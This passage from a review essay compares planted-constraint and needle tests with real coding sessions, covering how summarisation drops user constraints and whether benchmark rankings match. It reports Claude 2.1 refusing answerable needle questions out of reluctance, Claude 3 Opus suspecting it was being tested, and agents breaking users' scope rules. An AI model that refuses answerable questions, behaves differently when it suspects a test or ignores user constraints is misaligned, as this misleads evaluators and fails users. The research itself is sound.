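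Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, found a similar pattern in newer models, including GPT-5. They invented 100 users and gave each a conversation history padded to as much as 247,000 tokens. Scores fell as the history grew and as users expressed their preferences less directly. At 142,000 tokens, a one-sentence reminder helped GPT-5 about as much as more elaborate methods did.

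Their experiments also show that a list of possible answers can hint at the right one. Most models chose the right one of four options far more often than the 25% expected from guessing. When the researchers showed models a single option and asked whether it suited the user, scores were much closer to the 50% expected from guessing. They suspect that models were picking the odd one out. If a user dislikes something, the three wrong options all contain it and the right one doesn't, so a model can choose correctly without reading the conversation.

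### Triggers that arrive many turns later

A model given a conditional constraint must also notice when the condition applies. In TriggerBench, GPT-4o's rate of unprompted reminders fell from above 90% in the shortest contexts to below 40% at 100,000 tokens, though it still answered direct questions almost perfectly at that length.

Those figures are for constraints the user only mentions in passing. Yue gave a direct order, which should be easier to follow. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding an explicit request, such as asking for a heads-up, without changing the rest of the conversation. They also tried pairing the trigger with a second, unrelated request, since people seldom write to an assistant just to say they have arrived. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 responded correctly at 40,000 tokens. "State" covers cases like the cello, where the trigger almost never shares a content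 word with the constraint. "Rule" covers conditions such as "only after", where it nearly always does.

| Constraint and trigger | State | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in passing, trigger alone | 31.5% | 90.2% |
| Explicit request, trigger alone | 80.6% | 98.5% |
| Mentioned in passing, trigger with another task | 13.0% | 57.1% |
| Explicit request, trigger with another task | 40.7% | 83.5% |

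The last row is probably closest to a user who gives a clear instruction and then gets on with their work. Under those conditions, GPT-4.1 missed about one in six rules and more than half of the state changes. The difference between the columns is consistent with the argument about shared words, though the two kinds of scenario also differ in other ways.

A stronger model, GPT-5.2, erred instead by reminding users about problems they had already dealt with. With its reasoning set to high, it gave the needed reminder in 92.6% of cases at 40,000 tokens when the trigger came alone. But Zhang and colleagues also included conversations in which the user had already fixed the problem, for instance by restoring a security setting, and GPT-5.2 correctly said nothing in only 39.8% of those cases. A test that counted only missed reminders would make the model look excellent, even though its users would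 get many needless warnings.

Products that search past messages may handle triggers worse than these figures suggest. Such a search usually looks for messages similar to the latest one, so it can miss a remark about a cello when the user writes "I've arrived". GPT-4.1 scored 51.6% overall on the original short conversations with this kind of search, and 60.0% when it received the whole conversation. *Memory That Looks Forward* (2026) proposes a different way of ranking stored messages to address this failure.

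### How far better design answers the objection

Defenders of planted tests can reply that none of these faults comes from planting itself. Evaluators choose the wording, the constraint and the probe, and several have already made better choices. NoLiMa and much of TriggerBench remove the shared words, and TriggerBench's conversations stay on related topics so that the constraint doesn't stand out. PrefEval, TriggerBench and PM-Bench all test whether a model acts on the constraint without being asked about it. Wang and colleagues' two-answer probes don't mention the constraint either, and their baseline corrects for guessing.

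Practice is harder to rule out, because a constraint type stops being new once researchers publish it. *LIFT* adds constraints that apply to only part of an answer, whereas those in IFEval and IFBench apply to all of it, but it also releases a training set that developers can use to practice the new constraints. Developers can also train models to recall preferences unprompted. After training on 80% of PrefEval's topics, the small model Mistral 7B followed preferences on the remaining topics better than it had with any of the prompting or search methods tested. Users may notice that improvement too, but testing the model on more PrefEval questions can't show whether they would.

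The fixes are also spread across different tests. NoLiMa still includes a question about its needle. IFBench always puts the constraint in the user's latest message, so a model can do well on it and still fail to follow instructions given earlier. TriggerBench combines the most fixes, but a language model generated most of its scenarios from 82 human-written examples.

Removing every kind of help can overshoot as well, because real users do sometimes repeat themselves. Suppose that users remind the model of their preferences in a share q of conversations, and that o1-preview's results at 300 turns hold for them. The share of acceptable answers would then be

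98q + 14(1 − q)

percent. If users gave a reminder in a quarter of conversations, this would be 35%. A test that always reminds the model would report 98%, and a test that never does would report 14%, which makes the model look worse than those users would find it.

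## The case that planted tests make models look worse than they are

The opposite objection is that a planted item doesn't belong in the text around it. A careful reader who found advice about sandwiches in a set of essays on start-ups might take it for a mistake and ignore it. A user's own constraint usually concerns the task. The user may repeat it, and it often shows up in later work, as when a coding agent restates a rule while applying it. If such signs help models follow a constraint, a test without them will produce failures that users would seldom see.

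This is compatible with the complaint that odd needles stand out, because a model may easily find an out-of-place sentence and still not rely on it.

### Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus

When Kamradt tested Claude 2.1 in November 2023, the model often replied that the essays gave no definitive answer about the most fun thing to do in San Francisco. The following month, Anthropic's *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* offered an explanation other than poor memory. Anthropic reran the test but started Claude's reply with the words "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:", and the score rose from 27% to 98%.

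The needle and the essays hadn't changed, so the model could already find the sentence in most of the cases it had failed. The added line may have helped it search, but Anthropic attributed the failures mainly to reluctance. It had trained Claude 2.1 to avoid claims that a document doesn't support. In another trial, Anthropic inserted 'Declare May 23rd "National Needle Hunting Day"' into a long US spending bill. Claude noticed the line but was reluctant to say that the holiday was real. Many users would consider that reluctance sensible.

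Anthropic also asked Claude about a sentence that was originally in the essays, in which Graham recalls taking a snapshot of his company's website a few hours before the announcement of its sale to Yahoo. Anthropic shuffled the essays to move the sentence around within the 200,000 tokens, and Claude answered correctly at every position without the added line.

That comparison is the evidence the objection needs, but it uses only one native sentence. The question about that sentence repeated most of its wording, while the sandwich question asked for the "most fun" thing and the needle named the "best". Claude may also have known Graham's essays from training. Anthropic also reports 90–95% accuracy on the native sentence with the added line and calls this an improvement, which is hard to reconcile with correct answers everywhere without that line. The rise from 27% to 98% doesn't depend on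 the native sentence, and it shows that Kamradt's chart greatly understated how well Claude 2.1 could find a sentence.

Anthropic then added a nearly identical line to its own tests. According to the *Claude 3 Model Card*, published in March 2024, the line "improves recall by reducing refusals". The company also used 30 needles instead of one, and added a second filler text made up of Wikipedia articles and legal, financial and medical documents. Claude 3 Opus found the needle 99.4% of the time, compared with 94.5% for Claude 2.1.

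In one of these tests, the needle was the claim that an association of pizza connoisseurs had named figs, prosciutto and goat cheese the most delicious topping. Opus quoted the sentence, wrote that it seemed very out of place among documents about programming and start-ups, and added that someone might have inserted it "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". Anthropic commented that the contrived nature of the task could become a limitation as models improve.

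Opus's suspicion did no harm here because the added line had already led it to quote the needle. Without the line, an equally suspicious model might have declined to answer, as Claude 2.1 did, so an evaluator who leaves it out may be measuring reluctance to answer. But users don't write the start of a model's reply, and an evaluator who does gives the model the kind of help that made a large difference in PrefEval.

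Later models were also reluctant to answer. Chroma found in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to say they could find no answer when the filler contained similar but wrong statements. In one case, Sonnet 4 said a chat history didn't give two dates that were in it. Ambiguity seems to have caused these refusals more than oddness did.

It is also unclear whether models' reluctance about stray facts extends to instructions. A model has reason to doubt a stray claim about pizza, because nothing else in the documents supports it. An instruction from the user needs no such support, and Wang and colleagues attached their constraints to the user's own messages.

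### Filler and target from the same kind of text

If scores drop when the planted text doesn't fit the text around it, models should do better on a test where the two match. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LongBioBench, a benchmark in which the filler and the target are both invented biographies. For each person, a program picks a name and six other attributes, such as a birthplace, a hobby and a university, and inserts them into sentence templates. It strings biographies together to the chosen length, using about 1,250 of them for 128,000 tokens. The model must then answer a question about one of these people, such as what their hobby is. The target biography is no more out of place than the others, and the model can't know the answer from training.

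The researchers also moved the same target information into Paul Graham's essays, where it was out of place. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, the model they used for this comparison, did better there, which is the opposite of what the objection predicts. It scored 7.9 percentage points higher when it had to retrieve one fact, and 28.3 and then 88.9 points higher on harder versions that required more facts at once.

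Some of the accuracy gap between the two kinds of filler, and possibly most of it, comes from models confusing the answer with similar facts, though Yang and colleagues conclude that models use incoherence as a shortcut. LongBioBench's filler gives the hobbies of more than a thousand other people, and replacing it with Graham's essays removed nearly everything a model could confuse with the answer. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the length and the task the same, and accuracy fell as more biographies stated the same kind of fact as the target.

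The comparison was also unlikely to reveal reluctance like Claude 2.1's, because for these retrieval tasks the researchers told the model to output only the answer and started its reply with "Based on the provided context". This discourages refusals much as Anthropic's line does. None of the 18 models they tested was a Claude model.

One task in LongBioBench gives models credit for declining to answer when the information is missing. The model gets the same question with the target sentence present and again with it removed, and passes only if it answers the first time and declines the second. A plain needle test penalizes a model for declining too often but never for answering too readily. GPT-4o had the highest scores for finding and reasoning about facts but ranked lower when it also had to decline.

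Scores on LongBioBench also follow scores on more realistic tasks quite closely. Across 12 models, their correlation was 0.853 with scores on HELMET, a benchmark that uses real-world tasks, but only 0.559 with scores on RULER, an older synthetic benchmark in the needle style. The two synthetic benchmarks may agree less partly because RULER's needles fit the surrounding text less well, but RULER also uses numbers as needles, and some models are unusually good at retrieving numbers.

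Chroma's results are mixed on whether a needle's fit with the surrounding text matters, but none of them suggests that incoherence makes facts harder to find. Its researchers wrote some needles about writing advice and others about search technology, and placed both kinds in Graham's essays and in scientific papers. In the essays, models found the off-topic needles more easily. In the papers, the topic made almost no difference, even though one kind of needle resembled the surrounding text more closely than the other, by a wider margin than in the essays. All 18 models also did better when the researchers shuffled the filler's sentences than when they left them in order.

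### Conversations joined end to end

Evaluators often create a very long chat by joining many short ones, which makes the filler incoherent. In *Beyond a Million Tokens*, Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes tests too easy, because abrupt changes of topic help a model tell the segments apart. They instead used language models to write 100 continuous conversations, each following a storyline. Models still did worse as these conversations grew longer, so the decline occurs even without joined chats.

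Joining separate conversations could also make a test too hard. After a hundred changes of subject, there is some reason to treat the first instruction as no longer in force. This could matter in CONPACT, where the average chat context joins 128 conversations. Wang and colleagues reduced the jumps in topic by starting with one conversation and repeatedly adding the unused one closest in topic to those already joined. Each agent context joins about seven records of agents using tools, and each research context is a single unbroken run. All three kinds are about 100,000 tokens long, and the researchers planted the same 15 constraints in the first user message of each.

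The table shows how often the summary retained the constraint. The average covers six compaction methods, and the last two columns show how much the methods differ.

| Filler | Conversations or runs joined | Turns | User turns | Average retention | Qwen3 | gpt-oss, OpenClaw's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 128.4 | 519.3 | 257.2 | 1.1% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Research runs | 1.0 | 310.5 | 1.0 | 5.4% | 1.1% | 19.6% |
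| Agent records | 6.9 | 119.7 | 9.0 | 11.6% | 2.1% | 36.3% |

Planted constraints can also disappear from coherent filler. If joins were the main cause of the losses, the research runs should have the highest retention, but their average is less than half that of the agent records.

Joining separate conversations into one chat may still help explain why the chats did worst. In the three set-ups for which Wang and colleagues give lengths, the average chat summary had between 377 and 614 tokens, or three to five for each of the 128 conversations. The agent summaries had between 50 and 125 tokens for each record. A chat summary has to leave out nearly everything, and it has to cover 127 later conversations as well as any constraint from the first. One person's long chat may cover many subjects, but probably fewer than 128.

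The three fillers also differ in their number of turns. Average retention falls as the number of turns rises, and turns fit the data better than joins do, but three fillers would fall in this order by chance one time in six. The agent records and research runs also contain tool calls and their results, while the chats have none. Wang and colleagues say the low figure for chats may reflect both the longer interaction and the lower coherence.

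The choice of summariser can reverse which kind of context retains more constraints. With Qwen3, the chats had the highest retention. GPT-5.4-mini, which the researchers tested on contexts of 220,000 tokens, retained 28.3% of constraints in chats and 26.0% in research runs with Anthropic's summarisation prompt. With OpenClaw's prompt, it retained 6.7% in chats and 98.0% in research runs. Each research context at that length joined two runs, so the 98.0% figure shows that planted constraints can survive a join almost every time. OpenClaw's prompt describes a conversation with a coding assistant and has the model list a goal, progress and next steps. That format suits a research task much better than a collection of unrelated chats, so joins may do the most harm when the summarisation prompt is designed for a single task.

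The results without compaction give more support to incoherence as an explanation. By the formula for effective retention, the constraint had about 46% of its possible effect in the full histories of the research runs, 36% in the agent records and 19% in the chats. This order matches the number of joins, but it also matches the number of user turns, so the constraint may have had less effect because more requests followed it, whether or not they changed the subject. Evaluators could separate the two explanations by joining pieces of different research runs while keeping the length and the number of turns the same.

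### Constraints that don't fit the task

A constraint can be out of place even in coherent filler. One of the 15 constraints tells the assistant to draft emails but let the user send them. In the research runs, the agent could only search the web, open pages and find text in them, so a summary without the email rule would have served the research just as well. However, the constraint began with "For the rest of this session", which made clear that it applied beyond the current task. People do sometimes give instructions like that, and a good summary would keep them.

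Summaries also drop rules that plainly belong to the task. Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch in the ProgramBench benchmark. The first message told agents not to copy the original program or use the internet, and to write original code. These were single runs with no joins, yet the first summary dropped about one of the three rules on average. Across all summaries, Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73, so fitting the task protected the rules far better with Claude Opus 4.6.

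The best evidence that fit matters comes from real coding sessions. Salle and colleagues used a language model to identify 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction, and another to judge whether the next summary kept them. The summaries lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues' explanation is that an agent can recover a requirement about the product from its own files, but often can't recover an instruction about its conduct.

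The claim that real constraints shape the work therefore applies more to product requirements than to side constraints. An instruction to ask before deleting may not affect the work until the agent is about to delete something. A test that plants only side constraints would probably exaggerate how often models lose users' requirements in general, but not necessarily how often they lose instructions like Yue's.

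## Do failure rates match? Constraints lost when a conversation is summarised

In 2026, two teams measured how many constraints survive when a conversation is summarised. Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept 17% of the constraints they had planted, while Salle and colleagues found that summaries kept 81% of the constraints real users had given to coding agents. A forecast based on the planted constraints would therefore have greatly overestimated the loss in the real sessions, predicting 83% when it was 19%.

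The teams also used different summarising models, prompts, kinds of constraint and scoring rules, so planting the constraints may explain only part of the gap. Wang and colleagues tested natural constraints with most of the compaction methods they used on planted ones, which makes it possible to estimate how large that part is.

### What the two teams counted

Wang and colleagues planted each of their 15 constraints in 50 long contexts per scenario (chats, agent records and research runs). They tested GPT-5.4-mini on fewer, longer contexts. It retained about half of the constraints, which raises the overall average to 17%, while the other six methods averaged 6%. Only those six were also tested on natural constraints, so 6% is the fairer figure to compare with the results for natural constraints.

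The natural constraints came from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report problems with it. Wang and colleagues took two public datasets of coding agents working on reported issues, and kept runs of 90,000 to 110,000 tokens. A program searched the issues for phrases such as "don't", "should still" and "out of scope", and found 1,610 candidate paragraphs. A language model judged, in two separate passes, whether each paragraph contained a constraint and copied out its exact words. A third pass settled disagreements. The researchers then checked the extracted constraints by hand and ended up with 126, a set they call SWE-Natural. One example is an instruction to "just ignore the runtime errors" about sending tracing data.

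The keyword search favours prohibitions. Of the 126 constraints, 89 came from paragraphs containing a word such as "don't", "cannot" or "never", so the set probably underrepresents requirements that people phrase positively.

The research runs are the best planted-constraint test to compare with SWE-Natural, because both consist of unbroken runs of similar length with a single user message. The table shows how often each method retained the constraint.

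| Compaction method | Planted, research runs | Natural, coding runs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.0% | 17.5% |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes individual words | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 4, Anthropic's prompt | 3.6% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3, Anthropic's prompt | 1.1% | 22.2% |
| gpt-oss, Anthropic's prompt | 8.4% | 21.4% |
| gpt-oss, OpenClaw's prompt | 19.6% | 28.6% |

Every summarisation method kept a larger share of natural constraints than of planted ones, on average about 20% against 5%. But even the best method lost more than 70% of the natural constraints.

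Salle and colleagues took 269 constraints from 44 sessions in SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions. They used Claude Sonnet 5 to list the constraints that still applied when a conversation was summarised, and to judge whether each one survived in the summary. By its judgement 218 did, a loss of 19%. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from another company, as the judge, the loss was 24.5%. The two models' judgements matched for 89% of the constraints.

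The loss rate was 6.2% for feature requirements, 35.9% for process instructions (such as pausing for review between phases) and 36.8% for scope exclusions (such as "don't touch X"). These category rates rest on fewer cases. There were only 39 process instructions, so their true loss rate could plausibly be from 23% to 52%, and the range should be wider because several constraints often come from one session. In GPT-5.6 Sol's results, losses were also much higher for process instructions and scope exclusions than for feature requirements.

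### The summarising model

The clearest evidence on how the choice of model affects the loss of constraints comes from the three rules in ProgramBench. These rules fall between planted and natural constraints, since the benchmark's developers wrote them to prevent cheating rather than to test memory. Salle and colleagues kept the rules, agent software and summary prompt the same across models, and counted how many rules each summary left out.

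GPT-5.4 dropped an average of 1.76 of the three rules, so it kept 41% of them, compared with 9% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 83% for Claude Opus 4.6. The 74-point difference between the highest and lowest models is larger than the 64-point gap between 17% and 81%.

Some of that range comes from how often the models compacted. At the lowest threshold, across all the benchmarks, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted about 28 times per run and Claude Opus 4.6 about five times. A later summary can rarely restore a rule that an earlier one dropped, so frequent compaction lowers a model's average. The researchers also ran Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum reasoning setting and both GPT models at medium. Even so, the GPT models already dropped more than one rule on average at the first compaction.

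Wang and colleagues' planted tests support the same conclusion. With Anthropic's prompt, GPT-5.4-mini retained 54% of constraints in the agent records, against 18.5% for gpt-oss, although GPT-5.4-mini's contexts were more than twice as long. When Chen had one model write the summary and another act on it, violations depended mainly on which model wrote the summary.

The SWE-chat sessions ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so Claude models presumably wrote the summaries. If those models kept rules about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, the summariser alone could explain much of the difference between SWE-chat and SWE-Natural, where small or older open models wrote the summaries.

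### What the prompt asks for

The Anthropic prompt that Wang and colleagues used asks for the current state, next steps and lessons learned, but doesn't mention constraints. OpenClaw's prompt has a heading for them. Switching gpt-oss from Anthropic's prompt to OpenClaw's raised retention of natural constraints from 21.4% to 28.6%. Retention of planted constraints about doubled in the agent records and research runs, but in the chats it fell from 1.3% to zero.

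The researchers also tried a more direct request, adding one instruction to Anthropic's prompt that told the model to preserve every user constraint that should govern later responses. In the chats, this raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% with gpt-oss and from 3.3% to 37.6% with Qwen3.

Prompts in real products vary as well. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 published compaction prompts from widely used agent systems. Eighteen ask for the user's goals or constraints, two ask only for a task goal, and nine ask for neither. Some of the 18 may ask for the user's goals but not the constraints. A test whose prompt doesn't ask for constraints represents some real products, but it would overstate the losses in others.

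Claude Code's summarisation prompt is a likely cause of SWE-chat's high retention, but Anthropic hasn't published the prompt. *Four-Layer Compression*, an unofficial and undated description of the software, lists "All user messages" as a section of the summary. If that is accurate, the summary should keep most constraints in the user's own words. The loss of more than a third of process instructions would then be surprising, unless the model shortens the messages it lists.

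Not every model keeps constraints in its summaries when prompted to. In the ProgramBench runs, GPT-5.3-Codex dropped all three rules in 80% of its summaries, even though it was prompted to include "constraints, or preferences that should persist".

Some rules don't depend on the summary. According to Anthropic's documentation, users can put standing instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md in a project's main folder, and after a compaction Claude Code reloads most of what it loaded at startup. Salle and colleagues counted only constraints that users stated in the conversation. If users keep their most important rules in CLAUDE.md, the 19% figure overstates the share of all their rules that is lost.

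### Kinds of constraint and the standard for keeping them

Wang and colleagues planted only side constraints, while more than a third of the SWE-chat constraints were feature requirements, which summaries nearly always kept. Summaries kept only about 64% of SWE-chat's process instructions and scope exclusions, which are most like side constraints. Comparing planted side constraints with all of a user's requirements therefore overstates the gap in retention by about 17 percentage points.

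SWE-Natural also mixes the two kinds of constraint, because Wang and colleagues widened their definition for it to include restrictions on the delivered code, such as keeping it compatible with older versions. A summary of the code is likely to mention such requirements anyway, which may partly explain why SWE-Natural's constraints survived summarising more often than the planted ones.

The judges also applied different standards. Wang and colleagues told theirs to be strict and to count a constraint as kept only if the summary still stated it as an instruction. Salle and colleagues' judge for SWE-chat also accepted a summary that clearly implied the constraint. Suppose a user asks for an export button and the summary records that the agent has added one. The requirement would count as kept under the looser standard, but might not under the stricter one. The looser standard probably helps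 feature requirements more than instructions about conduct, because a summary of finished work implies what the user wanted built but seldom how they wanted the agent to behave.

Strict judging can't explain most of the gap, however. For ProgramBench, Salle and colleagues used a judge that marked a rule as dropped unless the summary explicitly stated it, and Claude Opus 4.6 still retained 83% of the rules. One of the researchers labelled 110 of those summaries without seeing the judge's verdicts. In 16 of the 21 disagreements, the judge marked a rule as kept and the researcher marked it as dropped, so the true losses are probably slightly higher than reported.

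### Session length and repeated compaction

Summaries of longer contexts lose more constraints. When Wang and colleagues shortened the agent records to 10,000 tokens, retention reached about 90%. With gpt-oss and OpenClaw's prompt, it was 59% at 50,000 tokens and 36% at 100,000. The average summary grew only from 533 tokens for the shortest contexts to 631 for the longest, so a summary of a 100,000-token context has to cover ten times as much material as one of a 10,000-token context in nearly the same space.

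Chen varied the length of the summary instead. Summaries limited to 300 words kept 88% of the rules, and those limited to 15 words kept 23%. An evaluator can therefore raise or lower the loss rate for planted constraints by choosing the lengths of the context and the summary.

Shorter sessions are unlikely to explain the better result in SWE-chat. Claude Code compacts a session automatically as it nears its context limit, so those sessions were probably long too, although users can also trigger compaction earlier. Fuller summaries may have helped.

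Wang and colleagues compacted each context only once, whereas long sessions go through several compactions. On ProgramBench, the summaries had dropped an average of 0.92 of the three rules at the first compaction, 1.93 by the tenth and 2.65 by the thirtieth. Each summary builds on the last, so the losses accumulate. These averages probably exaggerate the accumulation, because the models that compacted most often also dropped the most rules, and they supply most of the data for late compactions. Still, a planted test with a single compaction is likely to underestimate losses in very long sessions.

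### Constraints that the agent had repeated

The method that keeps only the last five turns retained at most 0.4% of the planted constraints in any scenario, but 17.5% (22 of 126) of the natural ones. The coding runs averaged 230 turns and the user's only message came at the start, so the last five turns did not include the original wording. Wang and colleagues explain that the agents sometimes restated a constraint as they worked.

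The researchers inserted the planted constraints into conversations and runs that had already finished, so no agent could mention them in its plans or check its work against them. The agent in a research run, for example, had never seen the rule about drafting emails. Planted constraints therefore lack a kind of redundancy that real constraints have, and testing with them makes real constraints look more fragile than they are.

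Restatement could account for the whole advantage of natural constraints over planted ones with gpt-oss. With OpenClaw's prompt, gpt-oss kept 36 of the 126 natural constraints. If those included all 22 that appeared in the last five turns, it kept only 14 of the other 104, or 13%, which is lower than the 19.6% it kept of the planted constraints in the research runs. If they included none of the 22, it kept 35% of the others. With Anthropic's prompt, it may have kept as little as 5% of the other 104, against 8.4% of the planted constraints. With Qwen3, the lowest possible figure is 6%, against 1.1% for planted constraints, so either something else helped or the agents had also restated constraints earlier in the run. Wang and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers could check how many of the 22 were kept.

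The 17.5% figure may be higher than it would be in live sessions. Wang and colleagues selected whole runs by length, so the last five turns come at the end of the job, when a coding agent often reports what it has done and which requirements it has met. In a live session, compaction usually happens before the work is finished.

Evaluators can avoid the problem by planting the constraint before the agent starts. Wang and colleagues did this in their inbox experiment, which used gpt-oss and OpenClaw's prompt. Of the 20 summaries, 5 (25%) kept the instruction, close to the 28.6% for natural constraints with the same model and prompt. The experiment tested a single constraint, and with only 20 summaries the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 47%. But there is no sign in these figures that a constraint is lost more often because an evaluator wrote it.

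### How much of the gap comes from planting

Across the same six methods, average retention was 5% for planted constraints in research runs, 20% for natural constraints in coding runs, and 81% for natural constraints in SWE-chat. Planting can explain at most the increase from 5% to 20%, about 14 of the 76 percentage points in total, because the constraints were natural in both coding runs and SWE-chat.

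Even the 14 points partly reflect other differences, such as SWE-Natural's product requirements and fewer turns. Agents' restatements are the only cause that clearly comes from planting constraints, specifically in a finished record.

The other 61 points come from some mixture of differences in the summarising model, the prompt, the kind of constraint, the sessions and the judge. We can't tell how much each contributed, because neither team ran the other's constraints through its own summarisers. ProgramBench shows that changing the model could account for a difference that large, but we don't know whether it did here.

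The 14 points are also specific to weak summarisers. GPT-5.4-mini with OpenClaw's prompt lost almost none of the planted constraints in research runs, so natural constraints could not have survived much more often. A developer forecasting losses in a product should test that product's own model and prompt at realistic lengths. Relying on a published average from other summarisers would probably cause a larger error than using planted constraints.

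### From lost constraints to broken ones

A retention rate doesn't measure how often agents do what users told them not to do. On SWE-Natural, models chose the compliant answer between 80.2% and 85.7% of the time after compaction, even though the summaries had lost most of the constraints. The method with the highest retention rate, 28.6%, had a compliance rate of 83.3%, while Qwen3 had a lower retention rate, 22.2%, and a higher compliance rate, 85.7%.

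Across six methods, restating the constraint after the summary raised compliance by 8 to 17 percentage points for the natural constraints in SWE-Natural and by 38 to 50 points for planted ones. Losing a natural constraint therefore reduced compliance much less in these tests. Planted constraints tend to be more arbitrary, so a model is less likely to satisfy them without being told. Chen found a similar contrast among planted rules. Compaction raised violations by 50 points for company policies that a model couldn't guess, but by only 6 points for safety norms that models learn in training.

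The natural compliance rates may be too high, though. A language model wrote the questions and both answers, and in the example Wang and colleagues give, the question ends by asking which behaviour is correct "given your instructions", a hint a real user wouldn't add.

A summary can also keep a constraint but change its meaning, which a yes-or-no count of retention may miss. Min and Chen ran an agent with OpenClaw's compaction on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, and traced 35 failed runs to their causes. In 15 of them, the agent had followed a summary entry that changed the task's meaning. One user asked the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into an instruction to send the movie list, and the agent sent every title, including ones the friend hadn't asked for, even though the original request was still in the context.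 The 35 runs come from only ten scenarios, so the share could differ elsewhere.

*Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a case study of a coding agent, reports that users often complain that after compaction the agent still has its plan and instructions but gives them the wrong weight, or forgets how it and the user had been working together. A test that only checks whether a sentence survived compaction would miss most of these complaints.

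Four sets of results show how often agents broke constraints that the summary had dropped and constraints it had kept. For Chen's trials, the table uses a majority vote of three judge models on whether the summary kept the rule. One judge marked every rule as dropped, so a rule counted as kept only if both of the others found it.

| Setting | Broken when dropped | Broken when kept |
|---|---|---|
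| Chen's planted company rules and safety norms | 40% of 63 trials | 0 of 18 trials |
| Wang and colleagues' inbox | 28 of 75 sessions (37%) | 2 of 25 sessions (8%) |
| SWE-chat, constraints that came up again | 7 of 24 (29%) | 26 of 137 (19%) |
| ProgramBench, per rule and compaction | 23 of 3,940 (0.6%) | 3 of 1,040 (0.3%) |

The difference is in the same direction in all four, but it is large only in the planted tests. In SWE-chat and ProgramBench it could easily be due to chance, as Salle and colleagues acknowledge. Agents in SWE-chat broke 4 of the 7 process instructions that the summary had dropped and 3 of the 19 that it had kept. That difference is bigger, but one such result among several categories isn't strong evidence.

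Real sessions also give a model fewer chances to break a rule than planted tests do. In SWE-chat, 24 of the 48 dropped constraints that Salle and colleagues followed up never became relevant again.

Other causes of failure matter more than lost constraints in the real sessions. Of the 33 violations in SWE-chat, 26 involved constraints that the summary had kept, so keeping every constraint could have prevented at most seven. Agents broke 19% of the kept constraints. If they had broken the dropped ones at the same rate, there would have been only two or three fewer violations. On two of the ProgramBench tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule in 12 runs, and in 10 of them it did so before the first compaction.

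Multiplying the loss rate by the violation rate gives the share of constraints that an agent both lost and broke. This share was about 31% in Chen's 81 trials and about 3% (7 of 269) in SWE-chat. The gap is smaller when counted by session, because the real sessions contained about six constraints each. The seven violations affected at most 7 of the 44 sessions, or 16%.

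## Do model rankings match?

A planted test may rank models correctly even if its failure rates are wrong. To check this, researchers run the same models on a synthetic test and on more realistic tasks, then measure how closely the two rankings agree. Nearly all of these comparisons use planted facts instead of planted constraints, and realistic benchmarks instead of user logs, so they are indirect evidence about how models treat the constraints users give.

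### Spearman's rank correlation

The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. It is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. If no models tie,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks.

The table applies this to six models that *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested on texts of 128,000 tokens. The recall score measures how well a model finds planted items, and the other score measures how well it answers questions about novels and film scripts.

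| Model | Recall | Questions | Recall rank | Question rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.9 | 59.3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.2 | 43.2 | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 91.2 | 57.3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91.0 | 59.6 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.7 | 56.3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.6 | 54.8 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 28, so ρ = 1 − 168/210 = 0.2. A company that picked GPT-4o for its recall would have chosen well, but Llama 3.1 8B, which ranked second on recall, was the worst of the six at answering questions. Llama accounts for more than half of the 28, and without it ρ is 0.7. A correlation based on so few models is therefore weak evidence for or against a match.

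### Scores bunched at 100%

Three of the recall scores in the table are within half a point of each other, so a new set of test items could easily reverse their order. When several models score 100, the test can't rank them against each other. Each tied model gets the average of the ranks they would have filled, and ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks.

Yen and colleagues report basic needle test results for seven models. At 128,000 tokens, five of the models scored 100, but the same five scored from 5.9 to 50.0 at re-ranking, which means sorting search results by relevance. Across all seven models, the correlation (ρ) between the two tasks is 0.13.

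At 8,000 tokens, six of the seven models scored 100 on the needle test. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only one to miss any needles, scoring 96.8, but it was the best of the seven at re-ranking, so ρ is −0.61. This negative correlation depends entirely on the few needles Gemini missed. If it had found them, all seven models would have had the same needle score, and ρ could not be calculated.

A low correlation can simply mean that the test is too easy for the models taking it, or so hard that nearly all of them fail.

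### HELMET

HELMET was the first large check of whether synthetic tests rank models in the same order as realistic tasks. Yen and colleagues compared 35 models trained to follow instructions, using inputs of 128,000 tokens. The realistic tasks included summarising legal documents and novels, answering questions about books, and sorting search results. No synthetic task had an average correlation above 0.8 with the realistic tasks, and the basic needle test didn't exceed 0.8 with any of them.

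This is partly because most models scored close to 100 or close to zero on the basic needle test, which left few in between to rank. Harder recall tasks, which placed distracting needles around the right one, spread the scores out and produced rankings closer to those from realistic tasks. The best predictor was question answering over retrieved documents, especially HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need two passages to answer.

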